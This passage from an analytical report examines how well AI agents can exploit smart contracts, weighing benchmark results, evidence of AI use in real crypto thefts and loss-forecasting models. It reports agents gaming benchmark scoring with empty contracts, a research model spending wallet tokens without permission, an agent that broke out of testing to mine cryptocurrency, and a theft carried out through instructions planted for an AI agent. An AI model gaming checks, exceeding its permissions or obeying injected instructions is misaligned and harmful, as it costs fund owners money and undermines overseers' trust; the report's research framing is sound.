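An agent that can see later transactions during a test can also find the answer by studying the real attack on the public ledger, even if the theft happened after the model's training. In Park and Gleason's test, blocking this access reduced the success rate from 50% to 10%, a much larger drop than CyberChainBench found for newer thefts. Using only recent thefts therefore does not make a test reliable.

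Agents can exploit weaknesses in the scoring too. Huang and colleagues at first gave partial credit for any program that compiled, and some agents collected it by submitting empty contracts. The researchers then changed the scoring to require a profit.

#### Help from the researchers

Guidance can change a model's score as much as switching to a new model can. In the a16z crypto test, guidance increased GPT-5.4's success rate sevenfold, to 70%. But Park and Gleason wrote the guidance from the same 20 attacks they used in the test, so 70% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for new contracts.

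Results varied less between scaffolds. In the re-evaluation, an open-source scaffold outperformed the model developer's own in five of six detection comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. Most of these were single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### No successes in March and 12 in May

Two months after the re-evaluation, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 12 recent contracts in the updated SCONE-bench. The main possible reasons for the different results are the design of the tests and the strength of the models. Contamination does not explain the difference, since both tests used thefts that occurred after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

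#### Evidence that the design matters

All five models in the exploitation part of the re-evaluation came out in February 2026, two to three months after Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 solved 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench, but its successor, Opus 4.6, solved none of 22 in the re-evaluation. A stronger model in May cannot explain why Opus 4.6 did worse in March than its predecessor had.

SCONE-bench allowed eight attempts per contract and the re-evaluation mostly allowed one, but this difference alone does not explain the gap in results. If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of success on every contract and every attempt, which is the assumption most favourable to this explanation, solving 65% of contracts within eight attempts would imply a 12% chance per attempt. Three models of that ability, each making one attempt per theft, would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of all failing on all 22 thefts.

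Starting funds may also have affected the results. SCONE-bench gave agents a million coins, while agents in the re-evaluation had to prepare the tokens they needed. But the re-evaluation allowed six times as long per attempt, which should have helped its agents.

The 22 thefts may have been harder than SCONE-bench's, but all or nearly all configurations detected the flaw in six of them, and these six flaws were fairly simple. It is surprising that no model could exploit even one, especially as the same models exploited many of EVMbench's flaws. This failure and the low scores on EVMbench's own tasks suggest that the set-up limited the agents' performance.

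#### Evidence that the model matters

Mythos Preview is also much better at exploitation than the models in the re-evaluation. Cheng and colleagues report that it exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases on ExploitGym, a test on 898 known flaws in ordinary software, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but weaker evidence that it was much better at finding them. The agents in the re-evaluation failed at the exploitation step, so a model with this strength could have used some of the flaws they detected to steal funds.

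On SCONE-bench's 12 contracts, however, the next-best model still took about $20 million, compared with Mythos Preview's $35 million. The re-evaluation's score was most plausibly zero largely because of its design, while Mythos Preview's ability most plausibly explains why it solved all 12 contracts instead of most of them.

#### The comparison that would decide it

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running both models on the same 22 thefts in both set-ups.

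| | Re-evaluation's set-up | SCONE-bench's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 22 | Would measure the effect of design |
| Mythos Preview | Would measure the effect of the model | Would show whether the two effects combine |

The most informative missing test is to run Opus 4.6 on the re-evaluation's thefts in SCONE-bench's set-up. If it solved about half of them, the re-evaluation's design would explain most of its zero score there. If it again solved none, the thefts were probably harder, and a success by Mythos Preview on them would be strong evidence of a leap in ability. Mythos Preview suits this comparison better than newer models, which may have seen reports of the thefts in training. Running a known working exploit through the re-evaluation's set-up would also show whether it records a success correctly.

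### What the tests leave out

As in SCONE-bench, agents in the other tests have no competitors. Competition on a public blockchain reduces what each attacker can expect to earn, but it does not necessarily reduce the victims' losses.

No one defends the contracts during a test. Tests on past thefts start just before a real attack succeeded, so they include only cases where the defences failed and cannot measure how often a team would have paused the service or repaired the flaw in time. OpenAI also notes that widely used contracts receive more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit.

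Failed attempts matter less in a test than in a real attack. When researchers count the best of eight attempts, the other seven do not lower the score. A real attacker can also rehearse in private, but the blockchain may change before the attack, and a failed transaction can cost a fee and alert the defenders. False leads also take time and money to check. In one run on EVMbench, only 79 of the 274 flaws GPT-5.5 reported matched the auditors' findings, although some of the others may have been real flaws the auditors missed.

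The tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. Nearly all of CyberChainBench's cases fit into a single transaction, and EVMbench excludes attacks that depend on precise timing. The tests therefore largely omit slower attacks, which might give defenders more time to respond.

Finally, the tests stop once the agent has the funds, before a thief would have to launder them. CyberChainBench counts $1 million in stablecoins the same as $1 million in ether, although issuers can freeze stablecoins but not ether.

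## Evidence that AI was used in real thefts

Tests show that some agents could have carried out past thefts, but they don't show that anyone has used an agent to steal from a smart contract. Public evidence of such use is mostly circumstantial. Hacken knew of no code exploit in the second quarter of 2026 that forensic evidence tied to AI, and it said that linking model releases to the number of thefts was speculation. But it considers it established that attackers use language models to search for known flaws and to write exploits faster.

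### What the ledger leaves out

A blockchain records the transactions in a theft but not the earlier work of finding the flaw, which happens on a private computer or an AI company's servers. Thefts that exploit the same flaw can therefore look identical on the ledger, whether the thief read the contract's code for weeks, asked a chatbot to explain it, or had an AI agent examine thousands of contracts.

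Speed is a poor clue, because thieves ran their exploits as software long before language models could help. In general, the strength of a clue depends on how much more often it appears in thefts with AI than in thefts without it:

odds of AI after the clue = odds before × P(clue | AI) / P(clue | no AI)

If half of AI-assisted thieves attack old contracts, compared with 30% of other thieves, then learning that a theft targeted an old contract multiplies the odds that AI took part by about 1.7. A starting probability of 50% would rise to only about 63%.

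Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, said in Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) that proving AI use in an exploit can be difficult. She looks instead for changes in how attackers behave. A change across many thefts can suggest that attackers are using AI, even if no single theft does.

### Account records, seized logs and attack code

The best evidence would come from AI companies' account records, which can contain a user's instructions and the agent's actions. If those records included the name of a smart contract shortly before someone stole from it, investigators could match them to the time and address of the theft on the blockchain.

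Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic concluded that AI agents did nearly all the work. In most of the hacking operations the report describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The ShinyHunters case is good evidence that criminals use agents against real victims, but the attack targeted company networks, not smart contracts.

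Account records also have gaps. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and nobody keeps central records for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. One political hacker spent a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases to report and says they are not typical, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of attacks involve AI.

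Tools and logs from a thief's own computer could provide the missing evidence for open-weight models. But investigators would first have to identify the thief and get access to the computer, which is unlikely when the thief works for North Korea. Finding an exploitation agent there would show that the owner could have used it. Linking the agent to a particular theft would require logs that match the theft's contract, time and address.

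Traces of AI in the attack code are weaker evidence. A model may leave explanatory comments or a recognisable style, but contracts run on the blockchain in a compiled form that omits comments and most names. Even clear signs that a model wrote the code would not show whether the model found the flaw, since a thief could find it alone and ask a model to write the program. Hacken describes a similar difficulty in identifying AI-written code in DeFi services, because programmers edit and copy the code before release and their tools rarely record which parts a model wrote.

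### Inference from skill, speed and choice of target

Most public claims of AI involvement are based on inference. The Star's *AI-hacking threat pushes US$130bil crypto sector to the brink*, a republished Bloomberg story from May 2026, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen cybersecurity researchers. They judge whether an attack used AI by its sophistication, its methods and how hard the target was to identify.

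Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst now at TRM Labs, told Bloomberg that he strongly suspected North Korea of using AI to engineer the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, because its hackers had never worked that way before. Anthropic's findings partly support this reasoning. Its investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI gives individuals abilities that once required a skilled team. But North Korea already had skilled teams, and their attacks could also have become more sophisticated through practice, recruitment or longer preparation. A more sophisticated attack is therefore weaker evidence of AI use when it comes from North Korea than when it comes from an unknown individual.

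The researchers also told Bloomberg that the sudden increase in thefts was a clear sign of AI. The number of DeFi exploits almost doubled from March to April 2026, reaching a record. A forecaster cannot use this inference to test whether AI increases thefts, because if every jump in thefts counts as evidence of AI, the two will always appear to rise together.

AI use in the Binance theft is also unconfirmed. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the theft, but cites its speed and the spread of funds across thousands of wallets as signs that the hackers had at least used AI to improve their methods. Ordinary scripts can also move funds to thousands of wallets. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) states AI use as fact in its headline, but the article attributes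 the claim to experts and says it had not been confirmed.

For smaller thefts, the usual argument for AI use is that the attacker must have automated the search. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken said in DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* that attackers were probing thousands of contracts within minutes and trying identical exploits on many at once, which he called consistent with scripts or agents. This is good evidence of automation, but the attacker could have used either an agent or a conventional script that someone wrote after finding one flaw.

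The January 2026 theft of about $26 million from Truebit, a computing service, is often cited as possibly AI-assisted. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn told DL News that AI was likely used, because the flaw was in an old contract of the kind that AI makes easy to check. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, Chainalysis found that the same address had taken 5 ether from another service, Sparkle, twelve days earlier. Chainalysis concluded that the thief was searching methodically and had moved from a small target to a large one.

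A methodical thief need not have used AI. In the updated SCONE-bench, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 solved the Truebit contract, and Anthropic released both after the theft. This makes it less likely that an agent running an Anthropic model carried out the whole theft alone. It is less informative about whether a person used a weaker model for part of the search, because the benchmark did not test that.

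### Theft without an operator

No widely reported theft involved an agent that had no operator and took valuable funds from a smart contract. Grigera Naón reported the nearest case, in which an OpenAI research model spent test tokens from a wallet without permission while working on an assigned task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent called ROME that mined cryptocurrency without instructions. ROME used graphics processors that its developers had set aside for its training, so it took computing power rather than anyone's funds.

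Hacken lists a third case, in which a person stole about $174,000 by planting instructions that made an AI agent send a malicious transaction. Hacken calls it the first of its kind, although the earlier theft from the agent AIxbt was similar.

OpenAI and ROME's developers found these cases in systems they were running. If an agent acted alone on a rented server, investigators might see only an address receiving money and would probably blame an unknown person. The lack of a documented case is therefore only modest evidence that such thefts have not happened.

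### Exploits of old contracts

Newson's main evidence is that thieves have shifted toward attacking older contracts. CertiK counted 73 code exploits of contracts at least a year old in the first half of 2026, against 45 in all of 2025. The monthly rate more than tripled, from 3.75 to about 12. The 73 exploits made up 36% of the 204 code exploits that CertiK recorded in that half-year.

The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if these thefts cluster as strongly as those in Bundi's data, the two rates differ by about three standard errors.

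The rise in exploits of old contracts also helps to explain why CertiK's total count of incidents barely changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Phishing incidents fell by 69, but all other incidents rose by 68, from 213 to 281. If about half of 2025's 45 exploits of old contracts happened in the first half of that year, the increase in such exploits accounts for about 50 of the 68.

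AI is a plausible cause of the increase CertiK found in thefts from old, neglected contracts. GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per contract in the SCONE-bench sweep, and no human auditor could review a contract for that price. Urrutia argues that hackers once had to concentrate on valuable targets but can now profit from small ones. That change would lead to more thefts from old, neglected contracts, but other explanations would also account for the increase.

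#### More old contracts

The number of contracts at least a year old grows over time, even if thieves don't change their behaviour. Services also leave money in contracts they have replaced. Hacken describes three thefts from such contracts in the second quarter, from Aztec, Thetanuts and Raydium, which together lost about $7.4 million.

This could explain the whole change only if the number of vulnerable old contracts that held funds had roughly tripled within about a year. That seems too fast for ageing alone, but a reliable test would need data on how many such contracts there were in each period and how much money they held.

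#### Better monitoring

Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) notes that AI also helps researchers find thefts in large amounts of blockchain data. CertiK may therefore have found thefts in 2026 that it would have missed a year earlier, especially small thefts from forgotten contracts.

Better monitoring should lower the median loss by finding more small thefts. The median was $103,996 in 2025, according to CertiK's *2025 Skynet Hack3D Web3安全报告* (2025), and rose to $138,703 in the first half of 2026. This is only weak evidence against better monitoring as the full explanation, because the median covers every type of incident and the share of phishing fell.

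#### Copying between attackers

Once someone uses a flaw, other thieves can study the theft on the public ledger and look for contracts with the same weakness, so one discovery may lead to several thefts. Hacken counted seven thefts from bridges and other cross-chain services in the second quarter and found that most shared one general pattern. Those seven made up 37% of the losses from code exploits.

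A thief who copies an earlier attack could use AI to find similar contracts, but copying and AI have different implications for forecasts. A researcher could separate them by grouping the 73 thefts by flaw and counting only the first use of each. First uses should rise if AI is helping thieves discover flaws, but most of the growth should be in repeats if thieves are mostly copying.

There is fairly strong evidence that thieves now attack old contracts more often. AI probably contributed to the increase, because searching them for flaws has become so cheap, but CertiK's counts cannot show how much it contributed.

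### Exploits of unverified contracts

Chainalysis linked $36.7 million in losses to unverified contracts, whose source code is not public. Attackers have to study the compiled code instead, which takes a person longer to understand. Sully Hanif of Chainalysis told Cointelegraph that attackers now use language models to analyze compiled code on a large scale. If models have removed most of the extra work, attacks on unverified contracts should be more common than before.

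Four thefts account for almost the whole total. Truebit's $26 million loss alone makes up about 71% of it. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists the other three losses as $5.9 million at Trusted Volumes, $3.2 million at Aperture Finance and $1.4 million at Ekubo, which brings the sum for the four to $36.5 million.

Four thefts are too few to establish a trend. Testing for one would require comparable figures for earlier years and the amount of money held in unverified contracts. Chainalysis expects the number of unverified contracts to grow, which would give thieves more targets even if their tools did not improve. Monitoring firms may also have become better at recognising these thefts with help from AI.

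Some attackers could read compiled contracts before language models existed, and an insider may have seen the original source. SCONE-bench cannot show how much models help with compiled contracts, because its agents receive the source code. Testing the same agents on the same contracts, with and without the source, would provide better evidence than the $36.7 million figure.

### How the OECD labels AI incidents

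The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories about harm from AI, and has labelled at least three groups of crypto thefts as AI incidents.

- OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* covers more than $1.1 billion in DeFi losses over a year.
- OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* covers more than $1.4 billion in crypto losses over a year and names Drift.
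- OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) covers more than $600 million and names KelpDAO, Drift and the wallet company Zerion.

Each entry justifies its label with what a news article says. The first entry's stated reasons are that the article discusses attackers' use of AI coding agents and that the losses have already happened. It also cites the article's advice to leave DeFi as a sign of how severe the harm was. The entries mark the summary and reasoning as AI-generated and carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

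An investigator's suspicion can therefore be recorded as an AI incident without any new evidence. Two of the entries present AI involvement in the Drift theft as fact, although Bloomberg reported it as a suspicion and Hacken found no forensic link to AI in any exploit that quarter.

The dollar figures are also a poor measure of AI theft. The three add up to more than $3.1 billion, but they overlap and include losses that nobody has tied to AI. The number of entries mainly reflects press coverage. Newspapers write more about AI hacking when a company releases a powerful model, so the number of entries could rise after a release even if the number of thefts did not.

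### The dispute between Aráoz and Qureshi

In May 2026, Manuel Aráoz, the founder of OpenZeppelin, declared "all of DeFi unsafe" after thieves took about $630 million in April. By July, the attacks seemed to have slowed, and Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called the feared "hackpocalypse" a false alarm. Cointelegraph reported his argument that monthly losses were lower than before, even with April included. By his figures, the median theft had fallen from over $2 million to under $500,000, while the number of thefts had reached a record.

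Both men have a financial interest in the outcome. Alarm could bring OpenZeppelin more audit customers. Dragonfly invests in crypto companies, which lose value if people stop trusting DeFi.

#### Aráoz's evidence

April's losses only weakly support Aráoz's claim. The Drift and KelpDAO thefts account for about $577 million of the $630 million, or 92%, and neither exploited a flaw in a smart contract. Thefts by AI agents could still have been rising among the smaller incidents, but the total gives little information about that.

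Estimates of how "unsafe" DeFi is vary widely. DeFi held about $130 billion at the time. If all the code exploits that CertiK counted in the first half of 2026 had been in DeFi, the annual loss rate would have been about 0.23%. Pigi Finance's estimate, which Protos cites, is 3.37% per year over five years. Applied to $130 billion, that would mean $4.4 billion in annual losses, well above the $2.62 billion that Immunefi counted in 2022, the worst year for DeFi. The lower figure is probably closer to the average risk in 2026, but people with money in old contracts may face a much higher risk than people using a well-maintained lending service.

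#### Qureshi's evidence

Extra small thefts lower the median even if the large ones continue unchanged, so a smaller median doesn't mean that anyone is safer. If AI makes small thefts easier, forecasters should expect a record number of thefts and a falling median. This part of Qureshi's argument is therefore at least as consistent with alarm about AI as with his reassurance.

The trend in the median also depends on who compiles the data. CertiK's *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* (2024) gives a median of $230,784 for the first half of 2024. In CertiK's later figures, the median falls in 2025 and partly recovers in 2026. Immunefi's median for DeFi thefts fell steeply, but much of that fall came between 2022 and 2025, mostly before capable agents existed.

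Sources also disagree about whether the count reached a record. The Block reported that Blockaid and Immunefi each counted more than 200 incidents, the highest six-month count so far. The security firm QuillAudits counted only 87 DeFi hacks in the same period, worth $935.3 million, and CertiK's count was flat.

The claim about monthly losses depends on how an analyst treats outliers. The table applies three rules to CertiK's data.

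| Thefts left out | Average monthly loss, 2025 | Average monthly loss, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $279 million | $219 million | −22% |
| Bybit | $159 million | $219 million | +38% |
| Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO | $159 million | $123 million | −22% |

Qureshi's conclusion holds if the analyst keeps every theft or removes the largest from each year, but not if the analyst removes only Bybit. Excluding whole outlier months is also a problem because it discards smaller thefts, and an effect of AI would be easiest to detect in those. February 2025 had 57 incidents besides Bybit, with combined losses of about $87 million.

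Ajayi took a position between the two. He told Cointelegraph that AI had not replaced stolen keys and human error as the main causes of loss, but warned against confusing "not dominant yet" with "not coming".

#### After October

Qureshi's claim about total losses no longer held after the Binance theft. PeckShield's total for the first ten months of 2026 was $8.6 billion, more than twice any major compiler's total for all of 2025. But this doesn't show that Aráoz was right, because the thieves got in through Binance's staff and internal systems.

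There is little later evidence on code exploits. CertiK counted 34 in November, the same as the monthly average for the first half of the year, and they caused slightly smaller losses than in an average month. More capable models had come out since the first half, so the flat count is some support for Qureshi. However, one quiet month could mislead, and CertiK counted many more incidents of all kinds in October than in November.

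Qureshi was right that AI had not caused a wave of very large code exploits by July, and losses since then do not clearly show one. But his figures do not rule out a growing number of small thefts using AI, a pattern that CertiK's data on old contracts suggests.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

The most direct way to look for an effect of AI is to compare thefts before and after attackers gained access to a better model. This comparison can estimate how much AI changed the number of thefts without having to prove its role in any particular one.

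#### A series of code exploits

The series should use the date of each theft and include only code exploits, because a few very large key compromises would otherwise hide any change. Sorting the thefts takes care because the firms that compile them sometimes disagree. Chainalysis describes the Trusted Volumes theft as a $5.9 million exploit of an unverified contract. Hacken puts the loss at $6.7 million and counts it under access-control and operational compromises rather than smart contract flaws.

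The series also has to be long enough to distinguish a rise from chance. Hacken's count of code exploits rose from 28 in the first quarter of 2026 to 44 in the second, and some people took this as a sign of AI. If code exploits cluster as much as the thefts in Bundi's data, the second-quarter count would have had to reach about 63 for the rise to be distinguishable from chance at two standard errors. CertiK's larger count would need to rise by about 39% from one half-year to the next to meet the same threshold.

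#### A control group

A control group consists of thefts that the new model should not affect, but that depend on the same token prices, deposits and monitoring. The researcher compares the growth in the two groups:

estimated effect = (T₁ / T₀) / (C₁ / C₀)

where T is the number of thefts in the group that the model could affect, C is the number in the control group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the change. Suppose thefts in the affected group rise from 20 to 60, while those in the control group rise from 50 to 75. The first group tripled, but the control group grew by half, so the estimated effect of the model is a doubling.

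Key compromises and phishing would make poor controls because AI may help with those too. A better control group might be contracts with types of flaw that the new model cannot exploit in controlled tests. Thieves could still abandon those contracts for easier targets in the other group, and the comparison would then exaggerate the overall increase in thefts.

#### A dated change in access

A test of whether a new model increased thefts should compare thefts before and after the date attackers could first use it, which may differ from the date it was announced. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month DeFi exploits reached a record, but gave access only to selected organisations. Bloomberg found no evidence that the hackers had access, so the announcement is the wrong date to use for that comparison.

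Attackers may also get access to a model before its public release or through someone else's account. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days while seeking a pre-release Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

Preparation adds a further delay. The thieves who robbed Drift on April 1 spent about six months preparing, so they began around October 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Code exploits may take less preparation, but thieves still need time to adopt a new model. A gradual increase would be harder to distinguish from other trends than a sudden jump.

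Defenders often gain access to the model at the same time as attackers and fix some flaws before anyone can exploit them. A comparison then measures the model's net effect on thefts, which is what a loss forecast needs, but it may understate how much the model helps attackers.

#### Constant detection

A researcher comparing two periods must look for thefts equally hard in both. Old transactions on public blockchains are still available, so the researcher could run today's detection software over the earlier months and recount the thefts, instead of relying on the older, less complete count. People would have to check the new results as thoroughly as the old ones, because the software can mistake unusual trades for thefts.

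Another option is to count only thefts above a fixed size, because compilers are less likely to miss large ones. Protos generally uses a minimum of $100,000. But CertiK's median of $138,703 suggests that a large share of incidents fall below that level, and cheap AI searches would be most likely to add thefts in that range. Recounting the old transactions is therefore the better method, and the size limit can be used to check the result.

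## From test results to expected losses

A before-and-after comparison can detect an effect of AI only after the thefts have happened. To estimate losses in advance, a forecaster has to combine test results with estimates of how many people will use the agents, what they will attack and how much they will keep. The earlier formula for expected loss multiplied attempts, success and value. Dividing these further gives

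expected net loss = A × n × p × w × V × (1 − r)

| Factor | Meaning | How well researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A | People or groups who can use a capable model for theft | Partly, because release dates are public but most misuse is not |
| n | Contracts that each of them tries in a year | Hardly at all |
| p | Chance that an attempt produces a working exploit | Well in tests, poorly for contracts that nobody has robbed yet |
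| w | Chance that the thief reaches the money before anyone else does | Roughly, from the history of past flaws |
| V | Value taken in a theft | Well after a theft, poorly before one |
| r | Share frozen or returned | Well, but only some time later |

Multiplying the average chance of a successful exploit by the average contract balance can give a badly wrong estimate of expected loss, because the two are related. Suppose 99 contracts hold $1,000 each, and an agent has a 10% chance of robbing any one of them. Another contract holds $10 million, but thorough auditing has reduced the chance to 0.01%. The average chance is 9.9% and the average balance is about $101,000, so multiplying them gives an expected loss of about $10,000 per attempt. The true average is $109, because the agent almost never succeeds against the contract that holds most of the money.

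### Evidence for each step

#### Access

In May 2026, when only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of similar ability would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Until such models are widely available, a test of the strongest model overstates what most thieves can do.

Restricting a model delays access to its abilities but does not stop people from using other models. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested six models on 36 past thefts, with two runs per theft. OpenAI's o3-pro reproduced 23. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which anyone can download, reproduced 10 and 8. Nobody can count the people who run downloaded models for theft, so A is uncertain even when every release date is known.

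#### Attempts

Cost barely limits the number of attempts. In the SCONE-bench sweep, GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per contract. At that price, the $151.6 million that CertiK attributed to code exploits in the first half of 2026 would pay for about 124 million attempts. That is 13 times the number of contracts that developers deployed on BNB Smart Chain in the six months before the sweep.

AI companies could estimate part of n by counting the accounts that use their models to attack contracts, but some of those accounts would belong to auditors doing the same work for a contract's owner.

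#### Success

Opus 4.5 solved 65% of the recent contracts in SCONE-bench, all of which had a known flaw. GPT-5 succeeded on 0.07% of the contracts in the sweep, which had no known flaws. The first rate is about 900 times the second, mostly because few contracts have a flaw that an agent can use. A forecaster can multiply the higher rate by the number of flawed contracts that thieves try, or the lower rate by the number of all contracts they try, but should not swap the rates.

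The higher rate also depends on the set-up, which probably explains much of why all 110 attempts in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* failed.

#### The race to the money

Gervais and Zhou could date the origin of the flaw in 19 of the thefts they studied. They used the time between that date and the theft to simulate how often an agent would find the flaw before the real thief acted. The chance was 14% to 47%, depending on the model, if the agent started without delay, and 6% to 21% if it started a week late.

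For o3-pro, the share of flaws still open when the run finished fell from 86% with no delay to about 39% after a week. The paper's abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but it compares two different measures. The higher range is the chance that a run finishes in time, whether or not it finds anything, while the lower range also requires a working exploit.

The paper also states that half of the flaws stayed open for more than 24 days. Its simulation fits a median of 24 hours much better, because a one-day delay missed about half of them. Defenders would therefore have had much less time than the text suggests. The flaws date from 2021 to 2025, when most thieves were probably searching without capable agents. Gervais and Zhou note that past data would no longer apply if attackers had the same system.

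#### Freezes and returns

In CertiK's data for the first half of 2026, owners and issuers froze or recovered 9% of the stolen money. That figure covers every type of theft, and the share for code exploits alone could be lower. If thieves convert the money to ether or BNB in the same transaction that steals it, as agents in SCONE-bench can, owners will probably recover it only through an agreement with the thief or a seizure at an exchange.

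### Extrapolating the SCONE-bench trend

The simplest forecast skips all these steps and extends the trend in simulated revenue. If Mythos Preview's $35 million doubled every 0.7 months, the amount after a year would be

$35 million × 2^(12 / 0.7) ≈ $5.1 trillion

The extrapolated amount is impossible because it exceeds the value of all cryptocurrencies combined. They were worth $2.08 trillion on November 27 (EconoTimes, *Crypto Market Value Falls 3.74% to $2.08 Trillion on Nov. 27*, 2026) and $1.71 trillion on December 6 (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion*, 2026). The extrapolated amount is about three times the December 6 total.

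Code exploits also can't reach most of that value. Most bitcoin, for instance, is held at ordinary addresses that a private key controls. DeFi contracts held about $130 billion in spring 2026, and the trend would pass that amount in mid-December, a little over eight months after the release of Mythos Preview.

The slower doubling times from the SCONE-bench studies give smaller but still implausible results.

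| Doubling time | Simulated revenue one year after $35 million |
|---|---|
| 1.3 months | $21 billion |
| 1.1 months | $67 billion |
| 0.7 months | $5.1 trillion |

Real losses have not followed any of these curves. By mid-November 2026, the fastest-growing curve had passed $40 billion, while CertiK counted $21.5 million in losses from code exploits for the whole month. The trend therefore can't be used to forecast losses, though it may still be valid as a measure of what agents could take from test contracts.

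#### The limit on funds in flawed contracts

The main reason the curve must bend is that a thief can take only what flawed contracts hold. Let F be the total amount in contracts that an agent could exploit. A simple curve that starts with exponential growth and levels off at F is

R(t) = F / (1 + (F/R₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

where R₀ is the starting revenue and d is the initial doubling time. Suppose that F is $500 million, an invented figure. Starting from $35 million, revenue after a year would be $489 million with a doubling time of 1.3 months and almost exactly $500 million with 0.7 months. The same two doubling times gave results about 240 times apart without the limit. Over a year or more, a forecaster therefore needs to know F much more precisely than d.

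Nobody has a good estimate of F. In the sweep, Xiao and colleagues found flaws worth an average of $1.30 per contract tested. At that rate, all 9.4 million new contracts on BNB Smart Chain would have yielded about $12 million. This figure is very rough because it rests on two flaws, the sample covered only one kind of contract, and a single flaw in a large lending service could be worth more than everything else combined.

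F also changes over time. It falls when thieves empty a flawed contract, owners repair it or depositors withdraw their money. It rises when people deposit money in new flawed contracts, and when better models find flaws that earlier models missed in old ones. A new model could therefore cause a burst of thefts from existing contracts, followed by a lower rate that depends on how fast new flawed contracts attract deposits. Extrapolating the burst as an exponential trend would greatly overstate later losses.

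Market prices also limit how much a thief could gain, because selling a large share of all the tokens in DeFi would bring in far less than their recorded value.

### The A1 study and break-even values

Gervais and Zhou tested a system called A1 and published the first version of their study in July 2025, five months before the SCONE-bench results. A1 reproduced 17 of 27 thefts (63%) from an existing benchmark, VERITE, while ItyFuzz, an automated testing tool that does not use a language model, reproduced 10. Across all 36 thefts in the study, A1's best runs took $9.33 million in simulated revenue, including $8.59 million from a single contract, Uranium.

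A1 succeeded on 17 of the 27 VERITE contracts (63%), but it took only $9.2 million, or 18% of the roughly $51.9 million that the real thieves took from all 27. Four of the 17 successes earned almost nothing, but Gervais and Zhou counted them because A1 had used the right flaw. They had not designed the system to maximise revenue. A forecaster who multiplied the 63% success rate by the value of past thefts would have overestimated A1's revenue by a factor of more than three.

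#### When searching pays

Gervais and Zhou also calculated how much money a flawed contract must hold before it pays to search for one. Let ρ be the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, c the cost of checking one contract, and b the bounty for reporting a flaw as a share of the value at risk. If an attacker and a defender are equally likely to be first, the expected profit per contract checked is

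attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

The study assumes that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, checking a contract costs $3 and defenders earn a 10% bounty. An attacker then breaks even if a flawed contract holds $6,000, while a defender needs it to hold $60,000. If one contract in 100,000 has a flaw, these break-even values rise to $600,000 and $6 million.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed bounty of 10%, so it would be the same for any model at any cost per check. The dollar values are too low for the best model in the study. It cost an average of $3.59 per run and produced a working exploit in 54% of runs, whereas the formula assumes that a check never misses a flaw. With these two corrections, the break-even values rise to about $13,000 for attackers and $130,000 for defenders.

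"Defender" here means an outsider who looks for bounties. A contract's owner is in a better position, because the owner stands to lose the full value and has only one contract to check. If a thief would certainly find any flaw, a $3 check with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one is worthwhile for the owner once the contract holds $3,000, half the attacker's break-even value. The calculation is therefore a reason to worry mainly about contracts that their owners no longer monitor, because those contracts depend on outsiders.

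Bounty hunters may also earn more than the assumed 10% implies. At that rate, the defender's break-even value of $60,000 corresponds to a bounty of $6,000. Immunefi's payments for the first half of 2026 averaged about $16,000 per valid bug, although that average excludes searchers who found nothing.

#### More than one attacker

The formula includes only one attacker, but a profitable search would attract others. With four attackers and one defender, all equally fast, each attacker wins 20% of races, and the break-even value for attackers rises from $6,000 to $15,000. The chance that any attacker wins rises from 50% to 80%. More attackers can therefore make theft less profitable for each of them while increasing victims' losses.

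With a 50% chance that someone else reached each flaw first, GPT-5's expected revenue from the SCONE-bench sweep would have halved to $1,847, about $1,600 less than the sweep cost.

### Quantitative models of AI cyber misuse

Researchers at SaferAI, which studies how to measure AI risk, have built the most detailed published models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine types of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

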